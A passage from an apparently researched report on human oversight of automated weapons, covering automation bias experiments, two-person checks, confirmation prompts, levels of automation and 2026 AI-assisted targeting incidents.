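where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who shoots 90% of enemies and 10% of friends has a *d′* of 2.56. Someone who shoots 95% and 20% has a *d′* of 2.49, which is nearly the same, but shoots twice as many friends. A display can therefore become more dangerous without making people noticeably worse at telling targets apart. In the delay experiment, Bryant and Smith found a strong shift towards shooting and no significant loss of sensitivity. Some loss is still likely, since false alarms rose while hits stayed about the same, and the experiment may have been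 too small to detect it.

People can instead become more reluctant to shoot when they see the uncertainty for themselves. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, in which the figures' appearance and behaviour varied. When friends did not always look or act like friends, participants became much more reluctant to shoot, and their false-alarm rate did not rise. They could see the odd-looking friends, whereas the late map looked exactly like an accurate one.

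### Students, safe rooms and frequent errors

Laboratory experiments can establish cause in a way that accident inquiries cannot, because an experimenter can give the same people the same task with one feature changed. Investigators cannot rerun the night of the *Gettysburg* incident with a fault warning on the screen. Experiments are usually more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size. In pilot studies for the checkpoint game, volunteers were so anxious to avoid shooting friends that the researchers added a story about enemies planning to attack an orphanage. A different story would probably have changed the error rates, even if late maps still did harm.

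Most of the participants were students or other volunteers, and they were in no danger. Danger might make a crew more careful, or it might leave them less attention for a confidence display. Chung and Wark report that uncertainty slowed inexperienced users significantly but not experienced ones, so tests on students may exaggerate how much a confidence display slows a trained crew.

The tasks also leave out much of the job. In the checkpoint game, figures appeared one at a time and volunteers could only shoot or not shoot. They couldn't call headquarters or send an aircraft to look, as a low confidence score ought to prompt crews to do. Experiments like this may underestimate how much confidence displays help crews who have those options.

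The aids' error rate is the hardest problem to fix. Dzindolet's aids were wrong on 10% to 40% of slides, which gives participants plenty of practice at catching mistakes. If an aid is wrong once in 10,000 cases, an experimenter running sessions of 200 trials would see one error in every 50 sessions, too few to study. Yet over-reliance should be worst with aids that rarely err. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

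## Tests of confirmation steps, second operators and delay

Besides showing operators how far to trust an aid, designers can make a weapon harder to fire by covering the firing switch, requiring a second person to agree, or making the operator answer a question first. A safeguard that works well against one kind of error can be useless against another.

### Slips, unauthorised launches and poor judgment

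A slip is an unintended action, such as catching a switch with an elbow. A hinged cover prevents slips because the operator has to lift it before reaching the switch. A two-step control, with one switch to arm the weapon and another to fire it, also prevents them. If an operator accidentally hits each switch in one shift in 1,000, and the accidents are independent, both happen in only one shift in a million. Practice weakens this protection because an operator who always throws the two switches in quick succession comes to do it as a single movement.

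Covers and arming switches do not stop an operator who decides to fire for a bad reason. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 intended to launch, so a cover over the control would not have prevented it.

Two-person rules and coded locks, whose best-known examples protect nuclear weapons, prevent people from launching a weapon without authority. In a launch centre for US Minuteman missiles, two officers receive a coded order and compare it with codes in a safe that neither can open alone. If the codes match, both officers turn their keys simultaneously, in switches too far apart for one person to reach. An immediate launch normally also needs a second crew at another centre to do the same. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside the weapon, which will not arm until someone enters the correct code. The crew does not hold this code, and higher command releases it only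 when it authorises use.

The public record shows no launch of a US nuclear weapon without authority, which is decent evidence that the locks on these weapons work. But the locks only establish that an order is genuine. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts how, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of an American attack was false and did not pass it on. If Soviet leaders had believed the warning and ordered a launch, the order would have been authentic and the locks would have opened. A second key on an air defence console would have the same limit. It would stop one rogue soldier, but not two soldiers who both believed a symbol that wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile.

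### What a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two people misses 10% of the errors put in front of them. If they check independently, both miss the same error only 1% of the time, a tenfold improvement. But if they trust the same screen, they tend to miss the same errors. Let *q* be the share of errors that each person misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same errors). The share that gets past both is

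*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

| How the second person checks | Correlation | Errors that pass both people, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From a separate source, such as a call to the airport | 0 | 10 |
| Partly from the same screen | 0.5 | 55 |
| Almost entirely from the same screen | 0.9 | 91 |
| By agreeing with the first person | 1 | 100 |

The correlations are illustrative, but they explain why adding a person often achieves less than adding a source of information.

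The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully in company as they do alone. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watchkeeping task as people working alone. If a colleague's presence raises each person's miss rate from 10% to 20%, two independent checkers together miss 4%. If it raises each rate to about 32%, the pair misses about 10%, the same as one person working alone.

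Adding a second checker with a veto also increases the share of sound attacks that are wrongly rejected. If each person independently rejects 5% of sound attacks, the pair rejects almost 10%.

### Two-person crews in a simulator

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested the idea on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew the aid made mistakes and their gauges and map were always right. Six times the aid failed to announce an event, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

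On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. Pairs did no measurably better than people working alone. If the two members of a pair had each missed 54% of the wrong instructions independently, both would have missed only 29% of them, and pairs would have followed about 1.8 of the six. The experiment was easily large enough to detect a difference of that size.

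Skitka tested prompts and orders to verify in the same experiment. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some crews also learned in training that they *must* check each instruction, while others learned only that they could. Neither the prompt nor the order had a significant effect. Students followed fewer wrong instructions when their training explained how people come to over-rely on automation and what errors result, averaging 2.59 against 3.84 with ordinary training. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not help them catch events the aid failed to announce.

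Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). A parallel study with professional pilots also found that crews made these errors, but it included no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show how much the second pilot contributed.

The student co-pilots had little chance to help. They had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed an error had to tell the pilot in time. A second weapon operator with a separate stop control and no other tasks might catch more errors. But real crews are busy too, and the air-warfare adviser on the *Vincennes* passed on false reports that the aircraft was descending, though the console in front of him showed the correct altitude.

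These results are not a reason to remove the aid. In an earlier experiment in the same report, although students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with about 84 for the other students.

### Answering before the machine does

Another approach has the operator look at the raw data and record "hostile" or "friendly" before seeing the machine's label. If the two disagree, the crew checks further.

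An operator's independent judgment helps because disagreements with the aid show the crew which tracks to check. Suppose the aid is right about 95 of every 100 tracks and the operator, judging independently, is right about 80. They will disagree on about 23 tracks, 19 where the operator is wrong and four where the aid is. By checking those 23, the crew examines four of the aid's five errors. If the operator sees the aid's label first and adopts it, there are no disagreements, and the crew checks none of the five.

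Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing functions. Most recent work on them builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), which compared three of them with two kinds of AI explanation and with no AI. One forcing function made people decide before they saw the AI's answer, one made them wait for it, and one hid it until they asked. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy hard thinking, so they may be least effective for the operators who most need to slow down.

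Later results are less encouraging. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested forcing functions in writing with an AI assistant and found that they did not always offset the harm from the assistant's false statements. People often added the AI's text to their own correct answers even when the two conflicted. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), also about writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. In the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, some participants over-relied on the algorithm even though everyone had answered before receiving advice.

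Writing tasks are very different from operating a missile console, so these studies are weak evidence about how large the effect would be there. The laboratory tasks also mostly leave out the risk that an operator who has declared a track hostile will defend that view against later evidence, as people on the *Vincennes* seem to have done once someone had said "F-14". A safer version would record the first view privately and let the operator change it without explaining why.

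### Prompts that people stop reading

Skitka's "Verify" prompt may have failed because it appeared every time. People respond less and less to a signal that recurs without consequence, an effect called habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply by the second viewing of the same warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

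Some evidence comes from daily work in hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of alerts that warn doctors about a prescription, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because so many of the alerts were irrelevant. But repeatedly dismissing irrelevant alerts can make doctors more likely to dismiss one that matters.

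The same thing could easily happen with a weapon. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5 of every 1,000 launches are aimed at the wrong target. An operator who confirms every launch is right to press "yes" 995 times. If the prompt appeared only when two sources of identification conflicted, it might come up on 20 launches, including four of the five bad ones, so one prompt in five would flag a wrong target. But this rarer prompt would not appear when every source was wrong in the same way, and the operator may take its absence as clearance.

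The content of the prompt probably matters as well. A crew that believes it faces a missile can answer "Are you sure?" without looking at the data again, but it would need to check the data to answer "Is the target climbing or descending?"

### Screens and the sense of responsibility

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances operators psychologically from their actions and makes them feel less responsible. Part of this distance comes from remoteness, since operators see symbols instead of people. Part comes from the machine's apparent authority, since operators who click "accept" on a computer's recommendation can come to feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings warns designers against cheerful icons and other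 features that make a weapon's controls feel like a video game.

Her argument draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 65% went to the maximum when the victim was in another room, compared with 30% when they had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate. This is good evidence that distance matters, but it concerns walls and physical contact and does not establish how much the look of a screen adds. Distance can also help judgment, because a drone operator in no personal danger can wait.

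If Cummings is right, some friction could make matters worse. A two-person rule lets each operator share the blame with a colleague, and a confirmation box can make a decision to kill feel like routine procedure.

Telling operators that they are responsible does not necessarily make them feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline-type pilots fly simulated flights with faulty automation and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. The instruction made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and careful people may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so a crew's sincere report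 that it checked is poor evidence that it did.

### When there is no time to wait

The main objection to friction is that delay can be fatal in self-defence. If a warship's operator is still answering a prompt when the chance to shoot down an incoming missile passes, the crew may die.

The usual reply is to reserve friction for attacks with time to spare. The spare time is

*S* = *R*/*v* − *k*,

where *R* is the threat's distance, *v* its speed, and *k* the time needed to launch and intercept. Take a missile approaching at 250 m/s and a defence that needs 40 seconds. At 20 km the crew has 40 seconds to spare, so a 15-second check still leaves time to shoot, though perhaps not to shoot twice. At 12 km it has eight seconds, and the same check loses the engagement. Software can do this subtraction continuously and offer the check only when it fits. A low confidence score could be a further condition.

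This reply is right for most attacks on ground targets, but it can fail in air defence. The Tornado looked urgent because the system had misidentified it, so a rule that waived the check for incoming missiles would have waived it for the Tornado too. Calculating the spare time from measured distance and speed, regardless of how the system labels the target, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since a friendly jet flying straight towards a battery really will arrive soon.

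Delay also helps only if crews use the time. Commanders who held Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 gained time, but the practice included no instructions on what crews should check before the standby ended.

### The dispute over targeting speed in the Iran war

In 2026 the argument expanded from consoles to whole campaigns. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react."

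Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He was listed as a witness for a September hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses at the hearing told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

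The time available to review each target depends on how many teams were working and when they started, as well as on the strike count. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Five teams working in parallel would have about seven minutes for each target, and 40 teams almost an hour. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. Resolving the dispute would require knowing the number of reviewers and the minutes they spent, and the public figures include neither.

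One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that also relays Bloomberg, lists old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI among the other causes investigators identified. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His opinion comes from outside the inquiry but is plausible.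 If he is right, Minab is another case in which a person approved a wrong label.

Ten more minutes of review might have saved the school if the reviewer had a recent photograph, but probably not if they could only reread the same outdated database entry. Central Command later made changes along these lines. Maven now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and analysts get more open-source material on civilian activity. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an outdated record can reappear.

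The self-defence argument is also weak for a target like this, because a building stays where it is, while a mobile launcher about to fire may leave or shoot within minutes. Surprise gave the planners a reason to hit many fixed sites in the first hours, but that reason weakened as the campaign went on. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

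Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, puts less weight on speed itself. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies current practice can speed up that kind of error. He thinks the largest risk is that nobody checks results afterwards. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, calls for a required pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A general halt would be hard to defend while Iran was firing missiles. Pausing only the strikes that relied on records as old as those used at Minab would disrupt operations much less and would directly address the fault exposed there.

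### A false report about a Chinese ship

A check did work that spring, but only narrowly. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that an intelligence report had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and one source called the report "entirely false".

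People caught the error by tracing the claim back to its source. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a CNN passage in which officials "dug deeper" into the report just before the operation and discovered that its author, an analyst at a special operations command, had used AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, which seems to be a misreading, since in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report. Keating points out that CNN does not explain how the error came to light. A required review or one uneasy officer may have caught it, and a required review would be much better evidence for formal friction.

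The earlier readers resemble the bottom row of the second-checker table. Many people across the military had seen the report, but they were all reading one analyst's claim. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a partisan retelling of CNN's story, says the analyst also used AI to format the claim as a standard intelligence product. If so, the report looked vetted to its readers when it had not been. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

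Boarding a ship takes hours to prepare, so officials had time to check, but they found the error only at the last moment. If a rule had required someone other than the author to trace the central claim to its original source before forces moved, the same check would have happened at the start of those hours.

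## Dividing the work between operator and machine: levels of automation

A confirmation step gives the operator a task after the machine has done most of the work. Designers make a bigger choice earlier, when they decide which parts of the process to automate. Many have described that choice using numbered levels of automation, although some researchers doubt that the levels help designers build better systems.

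### One scale, four kinds of work

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table condenses a later version that Hawley and colleagues presented to air defence officers.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| **1** | Nothing. The operator does all the work |
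| **2** | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| **3** | Narrows the set to a few |
| **4** | Suggests one |
| **5** | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| **6** | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| **7** | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| **8** | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
| **9** | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it |
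| **10** | Acts alone and ignores the operator |

On this scale, Patriot's semi-automatic mode is level 5 and its automatic mode is level 6. These levels describe the decision to fire, but not whether the operator or the machine identified the target. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing the work into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it.

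*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) describes how Patriot identified aircraft in the mid-1980s at its most automated setting. The next table applies the four stages to that description and to the launch sequence. The level numbers are approximate because the scale fits decisions better than it fits data gathering.

| Stage | What Patriot does | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
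|---|---|---|---|
| **Gather** | Sends IFF queries without waiting for the crew | 7 | 7 |
| **Analyse** | Weights the IFF reply, speed, height and route, adds them up and labels the aircraft | 7 | 7 |
| **Decide** | Proposes a shot, or fires unless stopped | 5 | 6 |
| **Act** | Selects a launcher, loads the target data and ignites the motor | 7 | 7 |

The two modes differ in only one row. In semi-automatic mode, the operator approves a label that the machine produced at level 7, so calling the mode "level 5" may lead an officer to picture a person in charge of the engagement. On the older Improved Hawk, the crew sent each IFF query by hand and weighed the evidence themselves, so they approved shots based on their own identification. A Patriot officer could change the weights or override a label, but Chinnis and colleagues thought this unlikely in most cases. Personnel also told them that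 the fully automated system bored its operators and queried aircraft often enough to damage their transponders.

### Better on good days, worse on bad ones

Automation should improve routine performance because the machine is fast and doesn't tire. But the operator then follows the situation less closely and gets less practice, so they should recover less well when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

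Three of them had helped test the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with +1 meaning that every increase in automation came with better performance. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over by hand after a breakdown. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation rose.

The pattern looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, where the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. This suggests letting the machine interpret the data while a person chooses what to do. However, only two of the six measured manual recovery, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule. The rule also wouldn't have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew chose to act on the machine's wrong analysis.

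In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. They found little sign of the trade-off among professionals. In one study of air traffic controllers, for instance, the degree of automation had no significant effect on any measure.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), with licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The operators followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling failures, and their measured situation awareness improved.

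Wickens and colleagues replied that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the computer aid kept working. They added that the awareness test required operators to say which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, and that operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

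The point about the valve is the strongest of these for weapons. A working aid ought to help people deal with a broken valve, but when a crew sees a friendly jet labelled as a missile, the aid itself has failed. The nuclear study is therefore poor evidence that such a crew would recover well. It does show that results from students can't be assumed to hold for experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex work.

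A newer air-traffic experiment, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), suggests one way to reduce the trade-off. It combined a highly automated aid with a simpler one that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. The combination could help people catch a failure of the highly automated aid as long as the highlighting stayed reliable, but it could do harm if both failed. In a weapon display that draws its highlights and recommendations from the same classifier, both would often fail together.

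### Identifying aircraft at low and high load

Chinnis and colleagues tested the division of work directly. They recruited 24 volunteers from schools and universities to identify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile, with about a minute to judge each one before it came into range. Four cues, such as whether the aircraft was in a safe corridor, were each correct 60% of the time. A fifth, the side of the screen the aircraft was on, was correct 76% of the time. The computer used only the first four, and the volunteers had to discover for themselves how useful the fifth was.

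Each volunteer worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified every aircraft themselves. In the screening condition, the computer labelled an aircraft when at least three of its four cues agreed and marked the rest "unknown" for the volunteer to identify. In the override condition, the computer labelled every aircraft and the volunteer could reverse any label. The hardest aircraft were those on which the computer's cues split two against two. For these, the best policy was to follow the fifth cue, and the table gives the share of choices that did so.

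| Aircraft on screen | Manual | Screening | Override | Computer alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 50% |
| **15** | 61.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 50% |

With six aircraft on the screen, the three arrangements did about equally well. With 15, manual performance fell sharply while screening held up. Screening clearly beat manual work at this higher load, but its lead over override could have been chance (*p* = 0.074). The gains in actual accuracy were smaller than the table suggests, because even the best policy was right only 76% of the time. At high load, operators correctly identified about 61% of these aircraft with screening and about 56% manually.

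The computer scored 50% because its cues were tied and it could only guess. Across all aircraft, the same cue reliabilities would give about 65% correct for the computer alone and about 77% for perfect use of all five cues. The experiment is good evidence that people can add information a machine lacks, but much weaker evidence that they are generally better than machines at identifying aircraft.

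Screening also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. The computer refers an aircraft to the operator only when its own cues conflict, so it misses conflicts with cues it doesn't have. On about one aircraft in five, three of the computer's cues agreed but the fifth cue, which it lacked, pointed the other way. Following the fifth cue was more likely to be right in those cases (58% against 42%), but the computer had already labelled the aircraft, which drew attention away from them.

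### Weapon release and missiles in flight

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on weapon release. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers conclude that, ethics aside, performance is a reason to leave release to the pilot. But a faster response on a monitoring task doesn't show that a pilot would notice a wrong target.

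Even a person who makes only high-level decisions can have too much to supervise. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a simulation in which operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles that they could redirect in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. This happened whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two, so the number of missiles probably mattered more than the rate of new decisions. Air traffic studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. These results don't establish 16 as a safe limit for other weapons, because a drone in its final dive needs attention every second, unlike a cruise missile on a long flight.

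Cummings and colleagues also describe two displays for matching missiles to missions before launch. One listed the details and did some simple filtering, which is about level 2 on the scale. The other was graphical and used a search program to narrow the choice to a few, which is about level 3. Military users found the first too much work and complained that the second hid details they needed to understand the problem.

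### Management by consent and by exception

Level 5 is also called management by consent, and level 6 is called management by exception. Their results differ only when the operator does not check a case in time.

Cummings and colleagues put the veto period in Patriot's automatic mode at about 15 seconds, which they judge too short to resolve false targets or to ask anyone else whether a track is friendly. If a check takes ten seconds and four tracks appear together, the operator can finish only one check before the period ends. The system then fires at the other three tracks if it operates by exception, but not if it needs the operator's consent.

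For those three, exception has the lower expected loss only if the chance that an unchecked track is hostile exceeds the usual firing threshold, which depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. That chance may well exceed the threshold during a ballistic missile raid over empty sea, but it will not when the sky is full of returning jets. This is a good reason to choose the arrangement by target type and location rather than for a whole battery. Doing so still depends on the software sorting targets correctly, which it failed to do in both Patriot accidents.

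Consent also leaves better evidence of what the operator did, because the system can record each approval, though an approval may have been careless. Under exception, an operator who agreed with the shot and one who was looking at another screen leave the same log.

### Automation that changes with the situation

In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) traces many of automation's failures to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation changes the division of work while the system is running, usually by giving the machine more to do when the operator is busy. Designers have proposed several triggers for this change.

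| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | The machine takes over IFF queries when a raid begins | Designers must foresee the event |
| **Schedule** | The operator works by hand for a few minutes each hour to stay alert | An attack may begin during those minutes |
| **Predicted overload** | A model of a typical operator forecasts trouble at 12 tracks | Operators differ |
| **Measured performance** | The operator's responses slow down | Errors may already have happened |
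| **Body signals** | Physiological readings suggest overload | Readings are noisy and vary between people |

Cummings and colleagues thought the last of these was not ready for operational use when they wrote. They cite simulator studies in which adaptive automation improved task performance, raised situation awareness or lowered workload. Valerie Gawron, a flight researcher writing in *Situational Awareness in the Tactical Air Environment* (1997), cautions that such systems have not always improved awareness as their designers expected. She adds that performance, workload and awareness can change in different directions, so a study that finds lower workload hasn't shown that the operator understands the situation better.

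Giving a system authority to fire when the operator's workload is high is also risky. Fifteen tracks on a screen could be an enemy raid or a squadron coming home. In the second case, a system that fired without the operator's consent would remove the human check when most of the tracks were friendly.

The operator or the machine can order a change in the division of work, or the machine can propose one and wait for approval. If the machine makes a change unannounced, it can cause the kind of mode confusion seen in the F/A-18 accident. An operator might approve a hostile label believing that a colleague had checked it, when the software had taken over that job a minute earlier. Frequent changes can also confuse operators. A system that takes over IFF queries at 12 tracks and returns them at 11 could switch back and forth as aircraft come and go, so it would be better to return them at a lower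 number, such as eight. A cautious design would let the machine take over queries and sorting without approval, with a clear notice to the operator, but would leave any change in firing authority to a person.

### Calling a play

Operators can also delegate packages of work prepared in advance, which designers call plays, after the rehearsed moves in American football. The MIT laboratory where Sheridan and Verplank worked built a simple forerunner in the 1970s. An operator taught a robot arm a sequence, such as unscrewing a nut and putting it in a box, and assigned it to a button. Pressing the button ran the sequence, and pulling on the control stick stopped it.

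For the missile crew guarding an airfield, a play might read "engage ballistic missiles from the east for ten minutes, and hold fire on all aircraft". The advantage over an automatic shift is that the crew know the arrangement has changed, because they ordered it. If they forget about it, the time limit still ends it.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the play while busy. Chinnis and colleagues warned that asking people to divide up the work themselves could defeat the purpose of giving them a computer. Their results give this some support, since volunteers under high load did better when the computer picked out the aircraft needing attention than when they had to find its mistakes unaided. Plays therefore look most useful when a crew can call them before the raid arrives. They are less useful against something the planners never imagined, and a play that stops the system from firing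 on any aircraft would also stop it from firing on a bomber.

### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of automation and called them "counter-productive". Its co-chairs argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operator work together. They also thought that levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in distinct grades and that one level applies to a whole mission.

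The board proposed three questions instead of a number: which tasks people and machines perform at each level of command, how that division changes during a mission, and what the designer gives up by choosing that division. In the F/A-18 accident, the officer who gave the order was at battalion, and the automatic mode was on at the batteries. Rating a battery "level 6" would not reveal that problem, but asking about each level of command might. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated the recommendation to defence contractors three years later.

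Part of the criticism applies only to the original scale. The 2000 model already gives each stage its own level, and adaptive automation lets the level change during a mission. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that further adjustments to the trade-off model can address some doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the engineer David Kaber defends levels on more practical grounds, as useful and the best guidance researchers can currently offer. They reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

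The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. The four stages are valuable as a checklist because they make a designer ask who identified the target as well as who approved the shot. There is much less support for using levels to predict how a trained crew will perform.

Industry is also split on whether levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their cockpit policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit a single scale. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels useful, nobody said yes. But carmakers have a standard with six levels of driving automation, though it leaves out automatic emergency braking.

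Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argues that nobody yet knows whether the classic trade-off holds for generative AI, because researchers established it with trained operators doing narrowly defined tasks. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was using generative AI. NASA course slides still teach stages, levels and the trade-off. They also recommend displays that make the automation's workings visible, so that people are better prepared when it fails.

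## Displays designed from an analysis of the operator's work

After deciding how to divide the work, a designer has to decide what the operator needs to see. One way is to list the steps of the job and give each step a field or a button, which works as long as the job goes to plan. Cognitive work analysis starts instead from the purposes of the work, the limits on it and the equipment available. It is meant to produce a display that still helps when the operator has to do something the written steps don't cover.

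*Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005), a report for Australia's defence science organisation, illustrates the difference with a house. Someone who records how a family comes home will note that they use the front door, but will probably miss the day one of them forgets the keys and climbs in through a window. A plan of the walls, doors and windows shows both ways in. The equivalent for a weapon operator is a display of what the weapon can still do, where it must not strike and what the sensors can detect.

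### Five levels, from purpose to hardware

The method comes from Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø, a Danish nuclear research laboratory. In the 1960s the group found that accidents happened even with extremely reliable equipment. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that they then studied 29 nuclear accidents and 100 in air transport. Human error accounted for about three-quarters of them, typically when workers met a situation the designers had not anticipated. The group judged that in nearly every case the workers could have coped if they had known the state of the system. They made this judgment in hindsight, but it is consistent with the case of the *Gettysburg*, whose watch team did not know that the ship's IFF was failing.

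Rasmussen's group later had six technicians think aloud while tracing faults in eight kinds of electronic instrument. The technicians kept switching between thinking about what the equipment was for and what its parts were doing, and between the whole machine and single components. Rasmussen built his abstraction hierarchy on this pattern. The table shows the hierarchy's five levels, using Naikar and colleagues' names, with examples for a station that controls loitering munitions.

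| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional purposes** | What the system is for | Stop attacks on a base within the rules of engagement |
| **Values and priority measures** | How to judge success | Civilian harm, attacks stopped, munitions left |
| **Purpose-related functions** | What has to happen | Identify, strike, call off |
| **Object-related processes** | What the equipment can do | The munition turns at 2 g; the link takes 0.5 s |
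| **Physical objects** | What is there | Munition, camera, radio, road, clinic |

For any entry, the level above gives its purpose and the level below gives the means of achieving it. For example, an operator can call off a strike (third level) to limit civilian harm (second level), using the radio link and the munition's ability to turn (fourth level). If the link slows, following these connections upwards shows which purpose is now at risk.

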